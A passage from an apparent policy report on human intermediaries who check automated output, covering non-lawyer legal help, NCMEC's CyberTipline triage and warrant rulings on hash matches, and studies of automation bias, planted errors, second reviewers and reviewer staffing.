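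The case against the rules is that most of the people they protect won't get a lawyer anyway. WFDD reports that more than 90% of low-income Americans can't get sufficient help with civil disputes. For them, the realistic alternative to a trained volunteer is a chatbot, a relative or no help at all. Ordinary consumer law can also punish fraud without stopping honest helpers, as the DoNotPay case shows. England and Wales require a law licence for certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, but let people without one give most kinds of legal advice. Citizens Advice has long relied on trained volunteers to give such advice.

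AI strengthens the argument for access. The tenant can ask a chatbot at any hour what she should do in her own situation. If it gives her the wrong deadline, a volunteer who notices may have to state only the general rule and hope she sees how it applies to her. It makes little sense to restrict the person checking the advice more tightly in practice than the machine giving it. This supports letting trained people correct specific errors, but it doesn't justify letting anyone run a whole case.

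Several states have begun to let non-lawyers do some legal work. Arizona has licensed legal paraprofessionals since 2021 to handle certain cases without a lawyer. Alaska's Supreme Court agreed in 2022 to let non-lawyers give limited legal help if the state's main legal aid organisation trains and supervises them. In 2024, South Carolina's Supreme Court approved a pilot in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, trains volunteers to give tenants narrow advice about eviction. Under such a scheme, a volunteer could tell the tenant to request a hearing before the deadline.

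Other attempts have gone less well. Washington State created a licence for legal technicians in 2012, but its Supreme Court decided in 2020 to phase it out, citing cost and low interest. In New York, the non-profit Upsolve wanted trained volunteers to advise people sued over debts. A federal judge allowed it in 2022, but an appeals court overturned that order in 2025 and told the judge to reconsider under a test more favourable to the state.

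Schemes like South Carolina's seem best suited to the work described in this section. Their volunteers learn one kind of case and its deadlines, and can pass anything unusual to a lawyer. An organisation elsewhere that wants to use navigators should have a lawyer write down what they may say, with examples as specific as the tenant's Monday deadline. Without that guidance, cautious volunteers will probably say too little to be useful, and confident ones may break the law.

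## Passing automated child-abuse reports to police

Rules on police searches limit what an intermediary in child protection may look at. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, is the US clearinghouse for reports of online child sexual abuse. It has received these reports through its CyberTipline since 1998.

According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Members of the public sent only about 170,000 of the reports. Online platforms sent the rest, and five companies accounted for more than three quarters of the total. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, to police as urgent.

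US law requires platforms to report apparent abuse material, enticement and trafficking once they know about it. But they don't have to look for it or send timely, substantive information, as NCMEC's Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Lost and Exploited*.

### One report, from platform to task force

Suppose someone uploads an image to a photo-sharing service. The service's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. If the hashes match, the upload is almost certainly a copy of an image somebody has already examined. If there is no match, other software may still flag the image because it resembles abuse material, but that is only a prediction.

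The platform then fills in the CyberTipline's form, where most fields are optional. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* lists what makes a report useful, including the file, the time of the upload and the IP address, which identifies the internet connection. The form has boxes to tick if someone at the company viewed the file or if the file is probably a meme.

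At NCMEC, software checks whether the image is a copy of one that staff have already labelled. Staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, recording details such as the type of content and the apparent age of the children. Recognising copies spares people from viewing the same abuse repeatedly and leaves them more time for new images. NCMEC also tries to work out where the upload took place.

NCMEC classes a report as a referral if it contains enough for police to act on, and as informational if it contains too little or if the image is viral and many people have already reported it. In 2025 it counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the total of 21.3 million reports, perhaps because some reports go to more than one country. About 77% of reports concerned uploads outside the United States.

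The Ohio report would normally go to one of 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are networks of police agencies. Officers there can investigate it, pass it to a local police department or close it. To find the uploader, they usually have to ask the internet provider which customer's connection was used.

The process can be very fast when the information is good. In a February 2026 case Shehan describes, NCMEC used data attached to images to find a possible address in Louisiana. The state's investigators identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of the referral.

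### Why it matters whether a person opened the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. It doesn't restrict companies that search on their own initiative. Police may also repeat a company's search without a warrant, provided they learn nothing significant beyond what the company found. So if an employee of the photo service opened the image and recognised abuse, a detective can open it too without a warrant.

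Often no employee has opened the file that a platform reports. Platforms may lack enough reviewers, or want to protect them from disturbing material. Google sometimes has a reviewer check a file flagged by a hash match and sometimes reports the file unopened, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. Courts disagree about whether the match alone is enough to let police open the file without a warrant.

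| Federal appeals court | States it covers include | Do police need a warrant after a hash match alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits | Texas, Ohio, Florida | No |
| Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits | New York, Virginia, California | Yes |
| Seventh Circuit | Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin | Undecided |

The Ohio detective can open the image immediately, but a detective in California would need a warrant for the same file, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether one is required. In March this year, the Fourth Circuit ruled that a detective had searched unlawfully by looking at files Google had flagged (*Fourth Circuit Holds Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Widening Circuit Split*, 2026). In July, the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion.

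In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), Judge Newsom wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that a computer comparing hashes is less likely to confuse two images than a person comparing them by eye. A Google employee had once examined an identical image, so the officer who opened the file learned nothing important that Google didn't already know.

The courts on the other side object that the employee examined another user's copy of the file. In a 2024 ruling reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Maher*, the Second Circuit reasoned that privacy rights are personal, so a search of one user's file can't remove another user's rights. It added that a match may well justify a warrant. Police in these states can therefore usually still see the file, but only after the extra work of getting a warrant.

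Newsom expressly leaves open whether police need a warrant when no person has viewed any copy of the file. This could easily happen with a new image that an AI system flags as probable abuse. New images are also more likely to show a child who is still in danger, so a platform with few reviewers would do well to have them check new images first.

In a January 2026 opinion available on FindLaw, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a state employee's warrantless viewing of a video that Snapchat had flagged by its hash. Nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the video first. Justice Crawford objected that the ruling permits greater government intrusion in reliance on companies' technology, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the docket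 for *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed his petition for discussion on 28 September.

A federal trial judge in Wisconsin had meanwhile ruled that an agent needed a warrant to open hash-matched images. The government didn't challenge that ruling on appeal, so the Seventh Circuit didn't need to settle the question. Its opinion, *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (Law.co, 2026), upheld a later search of the suspect's house because other evidence justified it. A Wisconsin detective can thus open such a file without a warrant for a state prosecution, but can't be sure that the evidence would be admissible in federal court.

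In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, so it has to follow the same search rules as police. The Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2024 that NCMEC therefore can't open a file unless the platform has indicated that someone there viewed it. NCMEC's analysts are trained to review these files and could spare police much of that work, but files without that indication go to detectives unopened.

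A platform employee could often have prevented the extra work by looking briefly at the file. Viewing such images is hard on the employee, so platforms that rely on hash matches aren't necessarily being lazy. But some platforms don't indicate whether anyone viewed the file. If an employee did view it and nobody ticked the box to record that, the detective may still need a warrant.

### Telling urgent reports from trivial ones

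For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police, prosecutors, defence lawyers, and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and struggled to tell which ones mattered. An officer might have two reports that each showed a user uploading a single known abuse image, and be unable to tell from them which would lead to someone who was abusing a child and which would lead nowhere.

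*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) illustrates this with an imagined detective who arrives at work to find eight new reports. Two are the lookalikes just described. The detective spends half an hour on another before realising it concerns a suspect already passed to local police under a slightly different username. Closing three reports of the same well-known meme takes 15 minutes. The detective then gets a warrant to open a seventh file and finds the meme again. The last report, about someone blackmailing a local child, is clearly urgent.

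Half of that morning's reports were about one meme. Sharing it is illegal because of what it depicts, but the people who share it usually mean it as a joke, and the child isn't in need of rescue. If the platform ticks the box for a potential meme, NCMEC classes the report as informational and police can easily set it aside. Many platforms don't tick it, sometimes because their software doesn't recognize slightly altered copies of an image.

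NCMEC could have noticed that the same suspect appeared in more than one report. By 2024 it had begun linking reports with similar usernames or other identifiers, but the linking didn't cover all identifiers, and some police forces used software that didn't display the links. Progress was slow partly because technology companies kept hiring away NCMEC's staff at salaries it couldn't match. The law also restricted its use of cloud computing, which made it harder to use modern machine-learning tools.

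These weaknesses showed on the first day that NCMEC received a million reports. Alex Stamos, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, recalls in Douek and Stamos's *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report* that NCMEC took a couple of weeks to clear them. It could do so only because nearly all of them were the same meme, which its staff could group with some new code. Stamos feared that a million different AI-generated images would bring down the whole system.

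The flood of AI-generated abuse material had not arrived by the end of 2025, judging by NCMEC's labels. NCMEC has identified about 158,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos since 2023. Even if it had labelled all of them in 2025, they would make up about 1% of that year's labelled files. The true number may be higher, since analysts can mistake a convincing fake for a photograph. But platforms still send many repeats, and in 2025 slightly under half of the images and 28% of the videos were unique.

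Congress has removed some of the obstacles that the Stanford researchers found. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, lets NCMEC store abuse material in the cloud and requires platforms to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. The old limit was a serious problem for slow investigations such as the one in the Braun case, where the agent first viewed the images about four months after the reports and applied for a warrant about two months later.

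The study relies on interviews, so it can't show how often officers choose the wrong report. Finding that out would require following a sample of reports, including ones police had closed, through to any arrests or rescues of children. The researchers recommended that NCMEC and the task forces work with outside researchers to study the link between reports and outcomes.

### Meta's tips and the REPORT Act

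Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent nearly 11 million of the 21.3 million reports in 2025. Investigators in New Mexico, a state that has sued Meta over child safety, testified in 2026 that many of Meta's tips were unusable. NCMEC has made similar complaints about Meta's reports nationwide. The Washington Times (2026), citing an NCMEC letter to Senator Charles Grassley, reports that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to open an investigation. NCMEC also found problems with nearly 1.2 million Meta reports about enticement and trafficking, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

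Meta (2026) replied to NCMEC's criticism in a letter to Grassley on 19 May. It says NCMEC's letter left out over 100 technical improvements it has made to its reporting since May 2024. It accepts several of the complaints. In mid-2025, for example, it began scanning more of Instagram and sent a wave of duplicate reports, a problem it says it has since fixed.

Another complaint was about software that estimates users' ages. When it classified a self-described adult as probably a child, Meta reported the case without adequately explaining why. Police told the company that they couldn't get a judge's permission to request records on that basis. Meta rewrote its explanation and began including at least 30 messages from the conversation, in case the user had mentioned their age. Since December 2025 it has also marked reports in which the software's estimate is the only sign that the user is a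 child. Police needed this context from the start, because a judge can't assess a prediction without knowing its basis.

Meta blames NCMEC for part of the overload. In September 2025 the two organizations introduced a new category for lower-priority sexual conversations, and NCMEC was supposed to class these reports as informational. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them straight to the task forces. After the error was fixed, Meta says, the task forces received about 45% fewer reports on matters other than abuse material.

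Meta has an obvious interest in this account, and NCMEC's complaints cover much more than one category. But if the 45% figure is right, a single mistake at the clearinghouse accounted for nearly half of one major stream of police work. An intermediary on this scale should regularly check where its reports are going and promptly ask recipients about any sharp increase.

The REPORT Act probably also contributed, because it extended mandatory reporting to enticement and child trafficking and raised the fines for failing to report. Shelby Grossman, the Stanford study's lead author, had already explained to Douek and Stamos that companies report anything a jury might later consider abuse material, because they could be fined for not reporting it. Stamos added that they face no penalty for reporting too much. The new law applied the same incentives to conversations, which are often harder to judge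 than images.

Platforms' reports of child trafficking rose afterwards, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Shehan thinks the increase gives a more realistic picture of a crime that platforms used to leave unreported. Meta says the law partly caused a surge in its own enticement reports, and acknowledges that the surge made triage harder for police. Both may be right, since a wider duty to report will bring in real cases as well as doubtful ones. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell how much of the increase comes from each, such as the share of reports that led to an investigation before and after the law.

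### A million reports from Amazon

Amazon is a much clearer case of over-reporting. Its AI division sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025 after scanning AI training data. None identified a suspect or a location, so police couldn't act on any of them. Amazon later had people review the reports and concluded that 99.6% were false positives and only 4,376 involved confirmed abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

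About 5% of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025 were false alarms from Amazon. They inflate the number of reports connected with generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 1.5 million such reports that year, but Amazon sent 1.1 million of them. Another 133,000 didn't contain enough information to show how anyone had used AI.

Amazon has since withdrawn the false positives, and people now confirm what its software finds on the public web before the company reports it. Amazon has also started attaching the files to its reports, which suggests that many earlier reports lacked them. If so, NCMEC's analysts had no files to check and couldn't have discovered the error themselves.

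### Why NCMEC passes the overload on

NCMEC is well known, has a role set out in federal law and has nearly three decades of experience, yet police still receive more reports than they can handle. One reason is that NCMEC can't turn reports away. The law directs platforms to report to NCMEC, which makes every report available to federal police, even those it has classed as informational. Police can therefore still find a report that NCMEC underrated, but only if they have time to look.

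NCMEC doesn't control how many reports arrive either. When European law barred platforms in December 2020 from voluntarily scanning for abuse material, reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The number of abused children presumably didn't fall nearly as much, so a drop in reports can simply mean that platforms have stopped looking.

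NCMEC also has little power over the companies that send the reports. It can't tell them what to search for, because a court might then treat the companies as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they find. The Stanford researchers found that this made NCMEC hesitant even to put good practice in writing. It has since become somewhat bolder, publishing guidelines on the REPORT Act and agreeing on the new category with Meta. Advising companies on how to describe a case is presumably safer than telling them what to look for.

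Companies can still ignore the advice. When NCMEC complained that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, TikTok replied that it had other priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem. The share of reports from the dating app Grindr that included any location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, and NCMEC called the company generally unresponsive.

Grassley had more success. In April 2026 he wrote to eight companies that together had sent 81% of the previous year's reports, and in August NCMEC told him that all eight had significantly improved. The committee's summary lists many specific changes but doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use. Some improvements, including those at Meta and X.AI, had begun earlier. Still, a senator's public letter seems to have led several companies to improve when NCMEC's own requests hadn't. NCMEC's *Briefly*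 calls for legal incentives for platforms to include details about users and victims, which would make better reporting less dependent on a senator's attention.

Finally, NCMEC can't hire more police. It traced about 1.9 million of the 2025 reports to individual states. If all of those went to the task forces, each would receive an average of about 85 a day. Better sorting would help officers choose among them, but it wouldn't increase the number they can handle.

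Unlike NCMEC, local police can opt out of handling these reports. Grossman told Douek and Stamos that more departments were joining the task forces overall, but some were deliberately leaving. The reports were often serious and about children in their own area, but they added to the workload, and departments feared liability if they didn't investigate quickly enough. When a department leaves, the children in its area are no safer, and the task force has one fewer department to send their cases to.

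## Keeping the human check from becoming a formality

A detective who has just closed a dozen worthless reports will probably read the next one less carefully. People who check machine output that is nearly always right face the same temptation.

Suppose a scribe checks 50 draft medical notes a day and should approve all but one, which contains a serious error. By the time that draft comes up, the scribe may have approved dozens of good ones in a row, and the bad one reads just as smoothly. The scribe can approve it with one click, but rejecting it means replaying the recording, writing a correction and perhaps arguing with the clinician while more drafts wait.

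*Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when a full check is worth the time. In its example, a reviewer needs three minutes to check each of nine figures in a financial brief, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking everything takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. This assumes that the party doing the checking is also the one that loses time to errors. An intermediary spends the 27 minutes, but the recipient loses the ten hours, so the intermediary will be tempted to stop checking too early.

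Errors also get through for reasons that need different remedies. With automation bias, the reviewer looks at the item but trusts the machine too readily. During long monitoring sessions, the reviewer may stop taking things in. A reviewer can also be alert but not know enough to recognise the error. Breaks help a tired reviewer and training helps one who lacks knowledge, but neither does much for someone who has doubts and defers to the machine anyway.

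According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review traced both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites aviation research in which pilots generally became less aware of their situation as automation increased, and lost skills they no longer used. Reviewers who never write notes from scratch may likewise become worse at judging them.

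### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers whose job is much like a legal navigator's. The researchers, from Cornell, Georgetown and the technology company Nava, recruited them from non-profits in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set the number of wrong suggestions in advance, from none to 21.

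Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot that was 96% to 100% accurate got 76% right. A chatbot that was only 53% to 73% accurate still raised the average to 57%.

The averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had both a correct suggestion and a plausible wrong one.

| Caseworkers' accuracy | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
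|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium questions | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

The drop on easy questions looks like automation bias, since most caseworkers could answer them unaided. On hard questions, most didn't know the answer in the first place. Only four questions were easy, so the 30% figure is rough.

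The table also suggests when a chatbot is worth having. On hard questions, a correct suggestion adds about 45 points and a wrong one takes away nine, so the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than 17% of the time. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds only ten points and a wrong one takes away 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than 81% of the time. Nava's own chatbot got 85% of the study's questions right. It may do better on easy ones, but the possible gain there is small, so an office could reasonably keep it for unusual cases.

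Caseworkers were very bad at judging the chatbot's accuracy. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. Caseworkers reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. They also ignored a lot of good advice, which Gosciak and colleagues consider the larger problem as chatbots improve. A manager who simply tells staff to be more sceptical may make this problem worse.

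The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so they measured whether caseworkers could recognise a wrong answer, not whether they would check it against the policy manual. At work, caseworkers can look up the rule, but they may not take the time. More than a third of participants failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the instructions.

They may not get much practice with the tool either. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot in which about 65% of caseworkers with access used it. Use declined over time, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, which is hardly enough to learn when to distrust a chatbot.

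### Doctors given faulty advice

Training people about AI's weaknesses doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

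Physicians given access to the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Because only half of the recommendations contained errors, the gap on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT at all, so some will not have seen the errors.

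The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from physicians not receiving a good recommendation rather than being misled by a faulty one. The caseworker experiment is better evidence that a wrong answer leaves people worse off than no answer.

Some studies find much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI assistance made pathologists less accurate in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. In 12 of those, the pathologist had adopted the model's error. The model made 120 errors in total, so the pathologists adopted about one in ten. Anyone judging a reviewer needs to know that proportion, because with a good model the overall rate of harm will be low even if the reviewer approves everything.

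### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many laws rely on a human reviewer as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address problems. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He thinks such rules often improve a tool's reputation more than its safety, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial tool without fixing it. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can both avoid accountability.

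Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review of its case and democratic approval.

The best reply comes from a field trial in which Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) gave child protection workers real-time support from an algorithm when they decided which cases to investigate. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, perhaps because the algorithm let workers concentrate on information it didn't have.

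Evidence from radiology is also encouraging. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. But counting disagreements leaves out any errors that both the radiologist and the tool missed.

These results are good evidence against the view that people add nothing. They are consistent with Green's proposal, since a field trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to have. A funder could apply the same standard to an intermediary. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* suggests asking whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions.

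### Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone"

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term is based on a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and managers had put up with a recurring fault for weeks. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was switched off, but attention quickly turned to the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

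*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, with no indication of which member was at fault. They rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. The scenarios were imaginary, but the result appeared even when participants imagined being the human member.

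The best reply to Elish is that people mostly blame whoever broke the rules. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which participants blamed rule-breakers more, regardless of whether the rule-breaker was a human or a machine. Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to its software, and the operators had no way of knowing anything had gone wrong.

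These findings are compatible, and together they should worry a reviewer. If an organisation requires a reviewer to check every item but sends three times as many as anyone could check, the reviewer breaks the rule every day and will look at fault when an error gets through. An intermediary should therefore promise only the checks it can do and record which ones it did. A clinician who signs a machine-written note can't limit the promise this way, because the signature covers the whole note.

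### Recording a judgement first

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the machine's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 physicians and 736 answers to dermatology questions. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time on their own. They could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and its sources, and their accuracy rose to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

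Physicians who had already committed to a correct answer often gave it up when the AI's wrong answer seemed well sourced. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the AI's citations supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its citations more leniently. Still, a reviewer should open the source and find the sentence that supports the claim.

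Explanations of the AI's reasoning are not a dependable safeguard either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. They reversed their verdict to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, 38 of them from right to wrong. These reversals introduced more errors than they corrected, even though every pathologist had recorded an answer first.

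Neither of these studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, but a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested both orders. *AI Consilium* reports that, in either order, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. More direct support comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing software so that people have to think before accepting its advice. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance but users liked it less than easier designs.

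Having reviewers record an answer first is probably worthwhile on a sample of items, even if it changes few verdicts, because it lets the intermediary count how often they abandon a correct answer. The intermediary can't learn this from the final verdicts alone.

### Planting errors

An intermediary can also put known errors into the queue to measure how often reviewers miss them. Airport security has long done this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

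Suppose an intermediary takes 50 correct medical notes, changes one important detail in each and mixes them with the day's work. If the reviewers catch 40, the estimated miss rate is 20%, and the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%. If one in 50 notes naturally contained an error, collecting 50 errors would take about 2,500 notes, and somebody would need to know which notes were wrong.

The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones. If every planted error is an absurd dose, reviewers will get good at spotting absurd doses, and the intermediary won't learn whether they catch omissions. The intermediary also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors before delivery, since reviewers will miss some of them.

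Planting errors is a good way to measure how well a check works, and the trial in Pakistan used it for that purpose. It is less certain whether planting errors keeps people who review AI output more attentive. *Counting the Bandages* ran controlled tests with planted errors, but its reviewer was another AI model.

### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose there are 100 errors, and two reviewers each miss 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 that the first one missed, which leaves four. But if neither reviewer knows that a particular drug comes in two forms, they may both miss the same errors.

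| How the two reviewers' misses overlap | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4 |
| Half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot | 11 |
| Completely shared | 20 |

In the middle row, neither reviewer can see ten of the 100 errors. Each also misses ten of the other 90, and about one of those is missed by both.

An intermediary can easily mistake agreement between its reviewers for thoroughness. If two reviewers each find 80 of 100 errors and their misses are independent, they would have only about 64 errors in common, so their lists would visibly differ. Reviewers with the same blind spot would both miss the same 20 errors, and their identical lists would make them look thorough. Planted errors can expose a shared blind spot, provided that whoever plants them doesn't share it too.

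The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict and preferably have different training, though neither condition guarantees independence. The transcriptionist and the doctor had different training, yet both let through an oxycodone order that was missing the words "as needed", which the doctor had dictated.

A second reviewer could be another AI system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from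 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the traffic light contributed.

Checking answers with a second model is promising for an intermediary that can't afford a second person. It makes sense to use a model from a different family, because models from the same family may well make the same mistakes. A reviewer could also become less careful when the second model approves a wrong answer, so the intermediary should include some wrongly approved answers among its planted errors.

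### Limiting the load and allowing rejection

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can check. A reviewer who has six hours a day and needs half an hour per item can check 12 items a day. If 40 arrive and the reviewer has to clear them all, each gets nine minutes. It would be better to check the 12 most important items properly and label the other 28 as unchecked, so that the recipient knows which ones were reviewed.

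Experiments give less support to the idea that haste makes people defer to a machine more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists abandoned a correct answer to follow the machine in about 7% of all assessments, with or without time pressure, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. An experiment with a short deadline also can't reproduce the effect of months of overload.

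Reviewers also need the authority to reject an item. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied scientists using AI agents in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that overseers need to understand the system, see what it is doing, be able to control it and have time to intervene. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it.

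The evidence for this measure comes mainly from accidents and fieldwork, not trials, but the measure is easy to adopt. Reviewers should be able to stop an item without the producer's permission, and should be paid the same for rejecting an item as for approving it. If they have to write a paragraph to reject an item but only click a button to approve one, the intermediary could ask for a sentence of evidence in both cases. The intermediary should also check whether anyone sent on the items rejected last month.

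## Working out how many people are needed, and whether the role scales

A backlog grows by the number of items that arrive minus the number checked. If 40 items arrive each day and one reviewer can check only 12, the backlog grows by 28 a day and reaches 560 after 20 working days. Labelling those items as unchecked is honest, but it doesn't slow the growth. A second reviewer would slow it to 16 items a day and a third to four, so it would take a fourth to stop it.

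### Why reviewers need spare time

Four reviewers who can check 48 items a day will still have a queue at times when 40 arrive, because several items may come at once and some take longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes items in order, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. The average wait before the reviewer starts on an item is u/(1 − u) times the average handling time, where u is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use.

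| Share of capacity in use | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with two reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 handling time | 0.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.3 |

If a reviewer can check 12 half-hour items a day, going from 80% to 95% of capacity adds fewer than two items a day. But the average wait rises from two working hours to nine and a half, or more than one and a half of the reviewer's six-hour days. At 100%, the reviewer never has time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing.

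Real waits may be shorter or longer than the model's estimates. If every item took the same time to review, waits for a single reviewer would halve. But AI scans often deliver findings in large batches, which lengthen waits and which the model doesn't account for.

An intermediary can work out how many people it needs by multiplying the items per week by the hours per item, then dividing by the hours each person can give at the chosen load. Suppose a legal aid office gets 180 enquiries a week and each takes 40 minutes, which makes 120 hours of work. If each intake worker has 30 hours a week for enquiries, four workers are enough only if they are busy for all of those hours. At an 80% load, each can give 24 hours, so the office needs five.

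The table shows that sharing a queue helps, so two small clinics might do better to share two scribes than to hire one each. This works only if each scribe can handle both clinics' notes.

Taking urgent items first helps even more. Suppose one item in ten is urgent and a single reviewer is busy 95% of the time. In the same model, urgent items would wait about one handling time instead of 19, and the rest about 21. But someone has to recognise the urgent items before checking them, and the eviction enquiry labelled "repairs" shows how that can fail.

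In some fields, the number of AI outputs to review has a natural limit. A clinic with 20 visits a day gets 20 draft notes, however fast the AI is, so it can plan its staffing years ahead. A company scanning software for flaws has no such limit, because it can run more scans or switch to a better model.

### Anthropic's backlog from May to November 2026

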